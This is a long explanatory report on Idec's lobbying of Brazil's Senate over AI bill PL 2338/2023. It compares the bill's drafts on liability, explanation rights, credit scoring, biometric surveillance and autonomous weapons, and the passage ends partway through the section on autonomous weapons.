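# Idec and Brazil's AI bill in the Senate (PL 2338/2023)

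## Idec, the AI bill and the Senate committee

Idec (Instituto de Defesa de Consumidores) is a Brazilian consumer association. In 2024 it pressed the Federal Senate to strengthen PL 2338/2023, a bill to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and objected to a draft that, in its view, removed consumer protections. It addressed its demands to Eduardo Gomes, the senator who wrote the versions of the text. The Senate approved his last version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025.

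### Idec before the AI bill

Idec was founded in São Paulo in July 1987. In its submission on the bill, Idec (2024) describes itself as a non-profit association maintained by its members, with full political and economic independence. It says its mission is to defend consumers in the broadest sense, which covers legal representation, education and work on ethics in consumer relations. In 2022 it still used the name Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor, so the Senate's papers contain both this name and the later one.

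The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Brazilian Institute for Consumers Defence (IDEC)*, credits Idec with more than 1,200 lawsuits to prevent or redress harm to consumers, and with safety work on condoms, playground equipment and medicines. Idec has also long been interested in digital rights. According to a profile on the site of CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, Idec contributed to the public consultation on the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's basic internet law, and helped prepare the Ministry of Justice's guidelines for electronic commerce.

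The closest forerunner of Idec's work on AI is its credit scoring campaign, Caixa Preta do Crédito ("credit's black box"). Lenders use credit scores to judge how risky it is to lend to someone, and companies increasingly calculate them with algorithms that borrowers cannot inspect. Idec also published a study of credit scoring and consumer rights and, in 2022, a free book, *O consumidor na era da pontuação de crédito*. Throughout this work, Idec complains that consumers lack information about their scores and are harmed when the system discriminates or leaks their data. Idec therefore had a developed position on automated decisions about consumers before PL 2338/2023 existed, and it cited the book in its arguments to the Senate.

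### Where the bill came from and how it works

PL 2338/2023 grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier bill, PL 21/2020 by deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which the Chamber of Deputies approved under an urgent procedure on 29 September 2021. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) describe its faults in a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations. The bill consisted mainly of principles and required no assessment of an algorithm's impact. It also made liability depend on fault, so people harmed by an AI system would have had to prove what its developer or operator did wrong, although even developers often cannot predict how such systems behave.

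Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, responded in February 2022 by creating a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Consumer questions were on its agenda from early on. The programme for a hearing on 29 April 2022 put consumption and marketing on one panel with competition, innovation and copyright (Senado Federal, *3ª Reunião, Ordinária*, 2022). The jurists published their report and draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, according to the Senate's log (Azevedo and colleagues give 6 May).

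The new bill took a different approach from the Chamber's. Marcela Mattiuzzo described two approaches at a Senate hearing in October 2023, where she represented Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumption and trade. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), some people favoured a law of general principles because Brazil did not yet have a well-developed AI strategy. Others wanted specific rights and duties immediately, so that these would shape how the technology developed. Pacheco's bill took the second approach.

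It combined two mechanisms. First, it gave rights to people affected by AI systems, among them rights to information, to an explanation of a decision, to contest that decision and to protection from discrimination. Second, it sorted uses of AI by risk:

- Uses of excessive risk are prohibited.
- High-risk uses are lawful but carry extra duties. The main one is an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines a system's effects on fundamental rights and sets out measures to prevent or reduce the harm.
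- All other uses face lighter rules.

A preliminary assessment determines which risk category a system falls into. In *Complementação de Voto*, an opinion from December 2024, Gomes defines it as a simplified self-assessment done before a system is put into use or on the market. The company therefore first classifies its own system, and its duties depend on that classification. By then, Gomes had also changed the assessment from an obligation to a recommended practice.

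Mattiuzzo objected that the two mechanisms did not fit together, because duties rose with risk but every system, however harmless, gave the people it affected the same rights. Ibrac asked the Senate to adapt the rights to the level of risk, whereas Idec later argued that transparency and explanation should apply to all systems regardless of risk. This disagreement matters when assessing claims that later drafts removed rights, because a right can stay in the text but protect far fewer people if it applies only to high-risk systems.

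### The committee and its drafts

The Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, on 15 August 2023. Gomes noted in the report of June 2024 that Pacheco had requested the committee and that its task was to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report and any new bills on the subject. The committee was given up to 120 days but took almost 16 months.

Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee, and Gomes became rapporteur on 23 August 2023. A rapporteur in the Brazilian Congress analyses the amendments to a bill, recommends which to accept and drafts the text the committee votes on. When the changes are extensive, that text is a substitute (*substitutivo*), which completely replaces the original bill. Gomes had to merge Pacheco's bill with several others, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020.

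The official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists 14 public hearings. Ten took place between 17 October and 1 November 2023, before Gomes had released any draft. Three more followed on 1, 2 and 3 July 2024, and the last was on 4 September 2024. At the October 2023 hearing where Mattiuzzo spoke, each guest had up to ten minutes, and the public could send questions online or by telephone.

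Gomes released the drafts in this order:

- 24 April 2024: a preliminary text, for comment.
- 7 and 18 June 2024: two formal reports, each with a substitute. After the second, senators asked for more time to study it.
- 4 July 2024: a revised substitute. The committee put off its consideration on 9 July.
- 28 November 2024: a further revision, after which senators again asked for time.
- 5 December 2024: the version that the committee approved. Gomes had filed another on 3 December, and the two lists of accepted amendments differ by one item, an amendment on rules for online content.

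Senators had filed six amendments before the first June report. The numbering had reached 198 by the time the committee voted. The substitute the committee approved became amendment 199 and went to the floor, where senators proposed 45 more amendments before the full Senate voted on 10 December.

A senator authored every amendment in the log. An organisation such as Idec could not table one, so its wording could enter the bill only if a senator adopted it or if Gomes, the rapporteur, wrote it into a new draft. Gomes was therefore the obvious person to lobby. The spring of 2024 was a good time to do it because he had put forward a text but had not yet made a formal recommendation.

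### The 2024 consultation

Gomes, the rapporteur, presented the preliminary text to the committee on 24 April. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes stressed that the text was a provisional view, not a formal report, and had been published early so that people could criticise it. Gomes described it as a synthesis of the Chamber's bill and Pacheco's, both favourable to innovation and protective of rights, and said it preserved the rights and guarantees of Pacheco's bill. Viana promised that the committee would evaluate each suggestion it received.

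Contributors had two weeks, until 8 May. Idec's submission carries that last date and is addressed to Gomes. It makes 11 points, and Idec sorted them by type:

| Idec's label | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Critical points (3) | Exceptions to the ban on real-time remote biometric identification; the exemption for AI based on open and free standards; autonomous weapons |
| Legislative gaps (2) | Credit scoring; the authority that would enforce the law |
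| Points to improve (6) | Liability; a right to non-discrimination; transparency and explanation; public participation; intellectual property; the definition of indirect discrimination |

Idec supplied replacement wording for most of its points, with deletions struck out in red and additions in green, which makes the document easy to compare with later drafts. Idec welcomed new provisions on sustainable innovation, workers, copyright and training, but concluded that the draft had reduced consumer protection in several areas. This conclusion contradicts what Gomes had told the committee two weeks earlier.

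Idec was one of many contributors. According to a complaint by the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS), a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, the Senate reported receiving more than 2,000 pages of contributions. In that complaint, *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024), ITS protested on 17 May that the Senate had not yet published any of them. It pointed out that the commission of jurists had released all 102 contributions to its own consultation, and that earlier consultations on the Marco Civil and on the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, had been just as open. By then the deadline had moved to 22 May. ITS considered the extension very short and asked the Senate to immediately publish what it had already received, so that people could read it while there was still time to respond.

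Without access to the contributions, outsiders could not check whether Viana kept the promise of a point-by-point evaluation, or see how many other organisations had asked for the same changes as Idec. A later draft that matches one of Idec's demands is therefore weak evidence that Idec caused the change.

In its ninth point, Idec called the draft's opportunities for public participation merely pro forma, because they were limited to consultations and hearings and required no one to account for the results. It asked for participatory governance to be included in several articles of the bill but proposed no wording on this point.

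### What the record shows of Idec's participation

Idec's formal participation was in writing and began before the bill. On 30 June 2022 it sent a letter to the commission of jurists in response to their consultation (Idec, 2022). The submission of 8 May 2024 followed, which Idec published itself. The Senate's list of papers attached to the bill includes letters from April and May 2024 by music and press organisations, Ibrac and the audiovisual union Sindcine, but not Idec's submission.

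No one spoke for Idec at any of the committee's 14 hearings. The names and affiliations in Senado Federal's log include no speaker from any other consumer association either, although the guests included representatives of banks and software companies, and the singer Marisa Monte. Most of the seven speakers at the hearing of 1 July 2024, on how to classify risks, came from business associations and start-ups. Idec may well have met senators or their staff in private, but these documents do not record any such meeting.

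Idec did have an indirect presence through Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Idec states on its website that it has been a member since the coalition was founded in July 2016, and the coalition's own lists include Idec both before and after the Senate debate. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a submission to the jurists sent on the same day as Idec's letter, names Idec among the coalition's 51 members. The coalition had 56 members in 2023 (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023) and 43 in 2026, still including Idec (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2026).

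The coalition had better access to the committee than Idec did. Paula Guedes, a researcher in the coalition's AI working group, spoke at the hearing of 2 July 2024, and people from several member organisations appeared at other sessions. In a speech on 24 April, Gomes thanked the coalition and the National Confederation of Industry by name for help with the draft's new chapter on promoting innovation, but did not mention Idec.

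Idec is a member of the coalition, but the coalition's statements are not necessarily Idec's own. Three people at Lapin, a public-policy laboratory that also belongs to the coalition, wrote the technical note of August 2023, and another member, Me Representa, reviewed it. Idec is not listed as an author or reviewer. The coalition had also published a letter supporting PL 2338/2023 in June 2023, when the text was still Pacheco's. Idec set out its own demands in its May 2024 submission on Gomes's rewritten draft.

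## Idec's demands on rights, liability and credit scoring

Idec accepted the bill's central idea, that riskier AI systems should carry heavier duties, and asked the Senate to add credit scoring to the high-risk category. But it objected to making people's basic rights, and the compensation they can claim if harmed, depend on the risk category of the system that affects them.

The May 2024 submission reproduces the April provisions that Idec wanted to change. The substitute that Gomes filed in early December shows what became of them. The full Senate approved that text with some adjustments and an exclusion for online content moderation. According to the Senate's log, it accepted none of the amendments proposed on the floor.

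### Liability for harm

Article 32 of the April draft required a supplier or operator to repair in full any harm its AI system caused, however autonomous the system was. For systems of high or excessive risk, liability was strict, so the victim did not have to prove fault, but each company was liable only for its own share of the harm. For all other systems, the draft presumed the company's fault and reversed the burden of proof, so a company could escape liability by showing that it had acted properly.

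Idec proposed deleting both rules and extending the article's opening sentence to make every supplier or operator strictly and jointly liable, whatever the risk category, in line with the Consumer Defence Code and the Civil Code. A victim could then claim the whole loss from any liable company without first working out how much each had contributed.

Idec's main reason was that AI systems are opaque. A failure may come from poor data, a security flaw or something the system learned, and the developers hold most of the information needed to find out which. Idec therefore thought that reversing the burden of proof would not be enough, because the victim would still face a dispute about fault in a long supply chain. It added that a fault-based rule gives companies less reason to monitor quality and makes the authorities' work harder.

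Idec also called a fault-based rule for the state flagrantly unconstitutional, because article 37, paragraph 6 of the Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, strictly liable. This is its strongest argument. For private companies outside consumer law, it relied on article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability for risky activities. This argument is easier to dispute because it depends on every use of AI being a risky activity, and under the bill's categories many uses are not.

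Business groups objected to the same article from the opposite position. In Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), 24 associations, including the software association ABES and the credit bureaux's association, argued that the two codes already provide for strict liability, and that a new regime would either discourage investment or add the cost of the risk to the product's price.

By December, Gomes had replaced the April rules with references to existing law:

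- Article 35 keeps consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code.
- Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special legislation. To decide which liability regime applies, courts must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, and the nature of the companies or bodies involved.
- Article 37 obliges the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a marked disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

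This is much closer to what the business groups wanted than to Idec's proposal. Outside consumer law, it also removed the automatic right to strict liability that the April draft gave victims of high-risk systems, a provision Idec had not contested.

### An example: one faulty system, two victims

Suppose an AI controller that regulates the temperature of refrigerators, a use the December text does not list as high risk, makes an error and lets the temperature rise. A family that bought one of the refrigerators falls ill from spoiled food, and a wholesaler that uses the same controller in its cold store loses its stock. Assume the courts do not treat the wholesaler as a consumer, and the developer can prove it took proper care.

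| Text | The family | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| April draft | Strict and joint liability under the Consumer Defence Code, as Idec reads the law | The law presumes the developer's fault, but proof of proper care defeats the claim |
| Idec's proposal | Strict and joint liability, now also written into the AI law | Strict and joint liability, so the developer pays even if it was careful |
| December text | The Consumer Defence Code continues to apply | The court decides whether the Civil Code requires fault; if it does, proof of proper care defeats the claim |

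Idec wrote that the Code undoubtedly applies to consumer relations and makes the whole supply chain, including software developers, strictly and jointly liable. The family would therefore gain little from Idec's wording, except to avoid a dispute over whether the AI law's weaker rule displaced the Code. The December text also settles that dispute in the family's favour.

The wholesaler has far more at stake. Under the December text it could still argue, as Idec did, that article 927 makes the developer strictly liable. But article 36 requires the court to consider the level of risk, and a refrigerator controller would probably count as low risk. The risk categories therefore still affect liability, which Idec wanted to prevent.

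### Information and explanation

According to Idec, the April draft reserved its stronger protections for high-risk systems and systems with relevant legal effects. Idec objected that people's rights would depend on how someone later interpreted those terms. It wanted transparency, information and explanation for every system, and a single set of rights that included the right to contest decisions and the right to human supervision.

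It proposed restoring two provisions. One was a right to an explanation of any decision, recommendation or prediction made by an AI system. The other was a right to information before signing a contract or using a system, covering:

- whether the interaction and the decision are automated;
- what the system does and how its use affects the person;
- who operates it and under what governance measures;
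- what part the system and the humans each play in the decision;
- which categories of personal data it uses;
- what measures protect security, reliability and non-discrimination, including the system's accuracy;
- anything else that later regulation requires.

Idec also argued that companies could keep their code secret but should publish the basic criteria behind their decisions. It said that if no one can explain a system's results, companies should not use it for medium-risk or high-risk purposes, or where it affects consumers. The bill has no medium-risk category. Taken literally, Idec's rule would keep opaque models out of most consumer services, even harmless ones.

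Article 5 of the December text gives everyone, whatever the system's risk level, the rights to know that they are interacting with AI, to data protection and to non-discrimination. Article 6 limits the rights to explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems, and explanations must respect trade secrets. Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a summary of the approved bill, describes the same division.

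In November, Gomes had also stopped using "relevant legal effects" as a test for stronger rights and duties, to tie them more closely to risk and increase legal certainty. As a result, when a system affects someone's legal position but is not on the high-risk list, that person has no right to an explanation under article 6 of the bill, but still has a right under the LGPD to have automated decisions reviewed.

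The word *aplicador* can mislead readers who compare the documents, because Idec uses it for the end user who needs protection, while in the December text it means the person or organisation that deploys a system and therefore has duties.

### Non-discrimination

Article 12 of Pacheco's bill was devoted to fair and equal treatment. Idec complained that the April draft had removed it, leaving only a timid mention of the subject in article 8, and proposed restoring the old text. Article 12 prohibited systems that could lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. It covered disproportionate effects linked to characteristics such as race, gender, class, age, disability and geographic origin, even where the criteria looked neutral, but allowed companies to treat groups differently for reasonable and legitimate purposes.

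Idec went further in its argument than in its proposed wording. It said operators should discontinue a system if they could not correct a bias that led to discrimination, or if the system was too opaque for anyone to check for discrimination.

Idec recovered a good part of this. Article 5 of the December text includes a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of illegal or abusive bias, direct or indirect, for all systems. The text did not restore the detailed list of characteristics or the explicit prohibition. Only public bodies and companies that run public services must discontinue a system, and only when an impact assessment identifies risks that they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce.

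### Credit scoring and the postcode evidence

Article 15 of the April draft required the SIA, the proposed national system of AI regulators, to regulate high-risk systems according to a list of criteria. Idec objected that the article did not mention credit scoring, and repeated its earlier campaign's complaints about opacity and discrimination. It proposed adding "credit scoring systems" as item XIV. The addition fits awkwardly because credit scoring is a use of AI, not a criterion, but Idec's intention is clear.

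In its argument about discrimination, Idec reports that the credit bureau Serasa Experian used the first three digits of consumers' postcodes in its scores, and that this produced an 83% correlation with the distribution of non-white people in those areas. Idec calls this the first publicly documented case of algorithmic racism in Brazil's credit system. It cites a chapter by Ramon Vilarino in its own 2022 book on credit scoring.

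The submission gives the figure without the data or method behind it, so the figure supports less than it may seem to. Postcode digits are only labels, so the correlation must involve something calculated from them, most plausibly an area's effect on its residents' scores, but Idec does not specify this. If the figure is a correlation coefficient of 0.83, racial composition would account statistically for about 69% of the variation between areas (0.83 squared). Because this compares areas, it does not show how many points an individual non-white applicant loses. It also does not show how much of the pattern would remain after allowing for income or past defaults.

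Even so, the figure suggests that a score can carry information about race without using race as an input. The old article 12 addressed this problem in its rule on apparently neutral criteria. Idec also quotes Bianca Kremer, another contributor to the book, who argues that using credit analysis in hiring feeds statistical discrimination, which means judging people by the characteristics of the group they belong to.

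Idec wanted credit scoring listed as a high-risk use, but it is not among the 12 in article 14 of the December text. Regulators could still classify it as high risk in two ways. They could treat credit as an essential private service, because article 14 covers systems that decide who has access to such services. They could also add credit scoring as a new use under article 15, whose criteria include discriminatory bias, harm to vulnerable groups and a lack of transparency, much the same faults that Idec had described.

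The decision would largely fall to the sector's regulator. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Gomes had told the committee in April that no one was better placed than the Central Bank to regulate AI in the financial system. Before extending the list, regulators would have to allow public participation, analyse the impact of the change and hear the affected industries. Until then, someone with a poor score would have the general right to non-discrimination but no clear right under the AI law to learn how the lender's system had reached it.

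### Open formats and the regulator

The April draft did not apply to AI systems based on open and free standards and formats, unless they were high risk or fell under the rules for foundation, general-purpose and generative systems. Gomes presented this as one of several exceptions he had added at the request of various sectors. Idec wanted to delete the exception, arguing that open systems, like proprietary ones, can be biased or misuse personal data, and that companies might choose open formats to avoid liability.

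Idec's concern about ordinary open systems was sound, but deepfakes, another harm it cited, were a poor example. The exemption already excluded generative systems, so the law would have applied to most tools that make deepfakes.

The December text no longer exempts these systems. Under Article 1, the SIA must instead create simplified rules for open and free formats that are not high risk. Gomes also rejected an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus that would have restored the exemption. This is close to what Idec asked for, although the regulators may still relax some duties.

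Idec was also concerned that the April draft did not name the authority that would enforce the law. It acknowledged that the legislature has limited power to decide this, but warned that the gap could make the law less effective and cause conflicts with other laws. Idec proposed no wording to fill the gap. By contrast, the business groups in Fórum Empresarial wanted a collegiate system in which no agency ranked above the others.

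Article 45 of the December text names the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, as coordinator. Sector regulators keep their powers, and the ANPD has full authority over activities without a specific regulator. This met Idec's demand, but Idec probably did not cause the change. Two weeks before Idec's submission, Gomes had already said he looked favourably on the government's request to appoint the ANPD, provided the authority was reorganised and strengthened.

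### Participation, intellectual property and indirect discrimination

Idec's three smaller points had mixed results. In his June report, *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) answered critics of the consultation by saying that the Senate receives and analyses contributions but does not publish them on a digital platform, as a popular consultation would. The December text requires public participation before regulators change the high-risk list, but it lets regulators decide when the public must take part in impact assessments.

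Idec also wanted the bill to protect intellectual property on the condition that its social function is respected. The December text omits that condition and adds explicit protection for copyright.

Idec's proposed wording comes closest to the December text in the definition of indirect discrimination. The April definition covered disadvantage to people belonging to a specific group. Idec proposed "affected subject or groups" because someone may also single out an individual, for example to persecute them. The December definition refers to an "affected person or groups".

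### Should the law cover every system?

In a position paper on the final draft, ABES (2024) argued for a much narrower law that would apply only to high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models. It complained that the bill was still "regulating the technology, not the use made of it", as translated in BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. Idec, by contrast, wanted the same basic rights and the same liability to apply to every system.

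The best argument for ABES's position is in the earlier letter from Fórum Empresarial. The business groups wrote that almost every Brazilian organisation will soon have some AI in its management systems, so rights that apply to all AI could lead to lawsuits on an unprecedented scale. Judges would then assess the systems, although sector regulators have more technical expertise. ABES also cited European figures in which 60% of companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment and 55% of small and medium-sized companies call it their greatest challenge. These figures concern regulation in general, so they are little help in estimating the cost of telling people that they are dealing with AI.

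CGI.br responded in a technical note on the bill that systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose have only a few simple duties: to inform people about the interaction, protect their data and not discriminate against them. It added that other laws already contain such rights. This weakens ABES's claim about costs, but it also means that the bill would add less protection for users of these systems than Idec's supporters might hope.

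Idec has the better argument on basic rights. A company usually makes the first judgement about its own system's risk, and it may be wrong. If the law entirely exempted supposedly low-risk systems, affected people would have fewer ways to discover the mistake, and the authority would have a weaker basis for correcting it. Idec is less convincing when it asks for full information and explanation for every system. Its proposed article would require the same disclosures for a spelling checker as for a system that decides on loans.

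The argument for Idec's position on liability is that risk categories estimate how likely and how serious harm may be before anyone uses a system. Once a person has suffered a loss, that estimate is a poor reason to make compensation harder to obtain. But joint liability for every system could make a small developer pay for a loss caused mainly by a larger company's careless use of its product. Idec's wording leaves any limits to the Consumer Defence Code and the Civil Code, and Idec does not discuss in its submission how the companies would divide the cost.

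## Idec's demands on prohibited uses

Idec also asked the Senate to tighten the prohibitions on real-time biometric identification in public spaces and on autonomous weapons. Idec wanted the exceptions to the biometric ban deleted, but the Senate kept them. The Senate did remove the qualifiers from the weapons ban, as Idec had asked. However, the bill does not apply to national defence, so the weapons ban covers much less than its wording suggests.

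### How the excessive-risk category works

If a use of AI falls into the excessive-risk category, no impact assessment or safeguard can make it lawful. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for the Chamber of Deputies, explains that some systems damage fundamental rights so badly that their potential benefits cannot outweigh the harm. The briefing reproduces article 13 as the Senate approved it. The article prohibits the development, implementation and use of AI systems:

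- intended to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, whether their own or other people's;
- intended to exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group to induce such behaviour;
- intended to assess people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime or reoffend;
- intended to enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
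- with which public authorities give people a universal score for their social behaviour or personality, and use it illegitimately or disproportionately to decide on access to goods, services and public policies;
- in autonomous weapons;
- for remote biometric identification in real time in publicly accessible spaces, with four exceptions.

Developers must also take measures to curb these uses of their systems.

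Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected to making some bans depend on a system's purpose, because intent is subjective and hard to prove. A tool that can generate child abuse material would escape the ban if its maker had built it for something else. In November, Gomes had written that this ban applied regardless of the company's intention. Five days later, Gomes filed a new text that moved it under the heading requiring a purpose. Developers' duty to curb misuse closes part of this gap, but article 13 does not specify what measures would be enough.

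The prohibited list also conflicts with the high-risk list. Article 13 bans systems that estimate the risk of someone committing a crime, but article 14 allows administrative authorities to predict offences from profiles of individuals and classifies this use as high-risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to move that use to the prohibited list.

Because the preliminary assessment is voluntary, a company may not check whether its system is prohibited until a regulator intervenes. The authority can reclassify a system after hearing the company. Patricia Peck, a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, saw this as a risk for investors. At the 1 July hearing, she warned that reclassification could bring extra costs or even put a system in the prohibited category after years of investment (transcript in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

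### Real-time biometric identification

Biometric identification uses physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics to find out who someone is. A typical example is a street camera that compares every passer-by's face with a police database. The ban applies only to identification, which the bill distinguishes from biometric authentication. Authentication compares someone with a stored model to confirm their identity, as when a stadium gate checks a ticket holder's face.

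The April draft banned the use of real-time identification in article 14, with four exceptions, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) reproduces in full. By December, Gomes had moved the ban to article 13 and extended it to development, but the exceptions had changed little:

| Exception | April draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal inquiries and prosecutions | Requires prior court authorisation, reasonable signs of involvement and no other means of proof; excludes minor offences | Same conditions |
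| Searches and emergencies | Victims of crime, missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety, under article 13-B of the Code of Criminal Procedure | Same cases, without the reference to article 13-B |
| People caught committing a crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years | Crimes with a sentence of more than two years, with immediate notice to a judge |
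| Fugitives and court orders | Recapture, arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court | Same cases |

Idec said the exceptions were so broad that they were almost the rule. It proposed a total ban, keeping only the article's opening sentence and deleting the exceptions. It also proposed deleting the paragraph that required excepted uses to be proportionate and strictly necessary, which would have had no purpose under a total ban.

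Idec's main concern was surveillance. It argued that the draft expanded facial recognition on the pretext of public security without making clear who would oversee it. It also applied its general argument about uncorrectable bias and unauditable systems to facial recognition and other surveillance in public spaces.

Idec referred the Senate to the open letter of #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"), a national campaign to ban facial recognition in public security. According to Idec, the letter explains more fully why such systems inherently violate rights and freedoms.

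### The campaign's submission and its evidence

The campaign sent Gomes its own submission on 9 May 2024, the day after Idec's. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, criminal justice organisations and a research group at the national school of the Federal Public Defender's Office joined it. Idec did not sign under its own name, but the submission, like Idec's, asked for every exception to be deleted.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies argued that none of the exceptions prevents mass surveillance, because a system looking for one person has to scan everyone in the area. Such scanning could discourage even people who are not in the database from expressing themselves or joining a peaceful assembly. The coalition was also concerned that using the technology to catch people in the act would put many more Brazilians' biometric data into databases.

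The fourth exception best supports Idec's claim that the exceptions were almost the rule. There are always outstanding arrest warrants, so a police force could cite this exception to keep its cameras running permanently. It requires a court order for the arrest, but not court approval for the cameras. The requirement of strict necessity might prevent this, but the police would be the first to interpret it.

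According to the submission, Pacheco's original bill required a federal law to authorise such uses and allowed fewer of them, but Gomes's first draft, in April, weakened this protection by removing the requirement and widening the exceptions.

On misidentification, the submission states that studies have found more errors for black people, especially black women. It also describes two Brazilian cases:

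- In Bahia, police violently stopped a mother and her son.
- In Sergipe, police escorted a football fan out of a crowded stadium. The authorities discontinued the system after the mistaken arrest.

Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* dates the stadium case to April 2024, the month Gomes released his draft.

These cases show that serious errors occur, but the submission gives no error rate for any Brazilian system. Even a low rate can produce many mistakes when a system scans a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 40,000 fans, ten of whom are wanted by the police, and wrongly flag one innocent person in every thousand. They would flag about 40 innocent people. If they recognised nine of the ten wanted fans, more than 80% of the alerts would be wrong. If the system makes more errors with black faces, a disproportionate share of those 40 people would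 be black.

The campaign's last argument was about cost. It cited Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, which calculated that the money spent on the system in Bahia could have paid for 1,500 ambulances, 300 emergency care units and more than 32 years of running a major hospital. The comparison gives a sense of the scale of the spending, but judging whether the system was worth it also requires knowing how many crimes it helped to solve or prevent.

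### The case from public security

Neither the approved ban nor Idec's version, which covered only real-time identification, would stop investigators from using the technology on recordings after the event. Biometric Update reports that the technology helped to identify people who stormed federal buildings in Brasília in January 2023, but this is a weak argument against Idec's proposal.

Idec's total ban is harder to defend in searches for missing people. It would prevent the police from using live facial recognition to find a kidnapped child, even with a judge's permission and for only a few hours. Idec did not discuss this case. An exception that required a court order and was limited to a specific place and a short period would have addressed much of Idec's concern about permanent surveillance, although the cameras would still scan everyone nearby.

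Senator Mecias de Jesus took the opposite position from Idec. On 8 July 2024 he filed two amendments, which Gomes summarised in the November opinion:

- Amendment 131 would have deleted the biometric ban altogether, together with the paragraph requiring the permitted uses to be proportionate and necessary.
- Amendment 132 would have released public bodies from the bill's governance measures wherever these endangered public security or hampered investigative tools. It also proposed changing the Penal Code to make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in a crime.

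The two amendments would have reinforced each other. Real-time identification is not on the high-risk list, so without the ban the main remaining safeguard would have been a separate rule requiring an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification. Amendment 132 could also have exempted the police from that rule.

Gomes rejected both. Against amendment 131, he argued that remote biometric systems produce false positives and false negatives, which mainly affect already marginalised and vulnerable groups. He also wrote that human supervision does not necessarily make a system less risky, because operators may trust its results too much. He made this second argument chiefly against another of the senator's amendments, on AI in the courts, but it also applies to the approved text, which relies on a public official to review each biometric match.

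Gomes's argument about errors is close to the campaign's, but it also counts against his own exceptions, because a system that misidentifies black people does so whether the police are looking for a fugitive or watching a crowd. He evidently considered the risk serious enough to keep the ban, but not to remove the exceptions.

He answered amendment 132 by saying that the bill deals with AI under civil law and does not specifically address criminal matters. This is a good reason to reject the change to the Penal Code, but a less convincing reason to reject the rest of the amendment, because article 13 itself regulates criminal investigations, arrest warrants and the pursuit of fugitives.

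According to Senado Federal, Peck raised a different problem at the July hearing: the exceptions mainly concern public security and leave the position of private security unclear. Shopping centres, shops, banks, schools and stadiums already use such systems, and farms monitor their boundaries with drones. Schools had invested in security after a series of attacks. Peck asked the Senate either to leave specific technologies out of the law or to add exceptions for private security and the protection of vulnerable people, but the approved text does neither.

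### How far the Senate met Idec's request on biometrics

The Senate rejected Idec's central request. All four exceptions remain, and they cover most of the reasons the police would have for using the technology. The floor vote left the exceptions unchanged. According to Senado Federal, the only change made on the floor was to the wording of article 44.

Idec did gain some safeguards. A judge must receive immediate notice when the police use the technology to catch someone in the act, and the permitted uses must respect the LGPD and due process. Article 23 requires an impact assessment before any use of biometric systems for identification. Coalizão Direitos na Rede still complained that the exceptions are in a regulatory limbo because the bill does not specify their risk level or governance rules. Given article 23, this is somewhat overstated, but the bill does not place the permitted uses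 in the high-risk category, so it is unclear whether people identified by the cameras can claim the rights that come with that category.

The bill only partly resolves Idec's complaint about oversight, because the ANPD's power to fill gaps between regulators covers economic activities, which do not include police surveillance.

The result is better for consumers. Apart from emergencies, the exceptions are for the police and the courts, so a shop that uses live facial recognition to identify its customers would probably break the law. Idec's proposal would have had almost the same effect, but the wording that Coalizão Direitos na Rede proposed to the Chamber in 2025 bans real-time identification only for public security, so that ban would not cover shops.

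After the Senate vote, Transparência Brasil joined the coalition and the campaign in opposing a proposal by Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, to loosen the rules on facial recognition in public spaces (*Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, 2025). A separate bill on the use of facial recognition by public bodies and essential services had reached the Senate from the Chamber by 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023).

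### Autonomous weapons

The bill defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The April draft prohibited only those that did not allow meaningful human control, that had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or whose use would violate international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

The draft then set conditions for the rest. Operators had to be able to limit where and when a weapon worked, prevent it from changing its mission without human approval, supervise it constantly and switch it off. Lethal systems needed a technical and legal assessment before anyone developed, produced, bought or used them.

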